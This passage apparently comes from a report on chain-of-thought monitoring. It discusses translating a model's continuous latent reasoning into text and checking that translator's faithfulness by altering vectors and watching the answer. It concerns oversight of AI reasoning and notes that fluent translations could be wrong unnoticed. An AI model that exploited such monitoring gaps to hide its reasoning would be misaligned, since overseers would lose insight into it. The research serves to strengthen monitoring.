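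*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers could train a second model to translate reasoning in continuous vectors into text. The translator would need correct translations to learn from, but *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) observes that continuous thoughts have no human-readable ground truth. A fluent translation could therefore be wrong without anyone noticing. To check the translator, developers could adapt a test that Korbak and colleagues describe for written reasoning, in which they alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If the translator reads a vector as "the subtotal is 12", replacing that vector with one the translator reads as "the subtotal is 15" should change the final answer accordingly.
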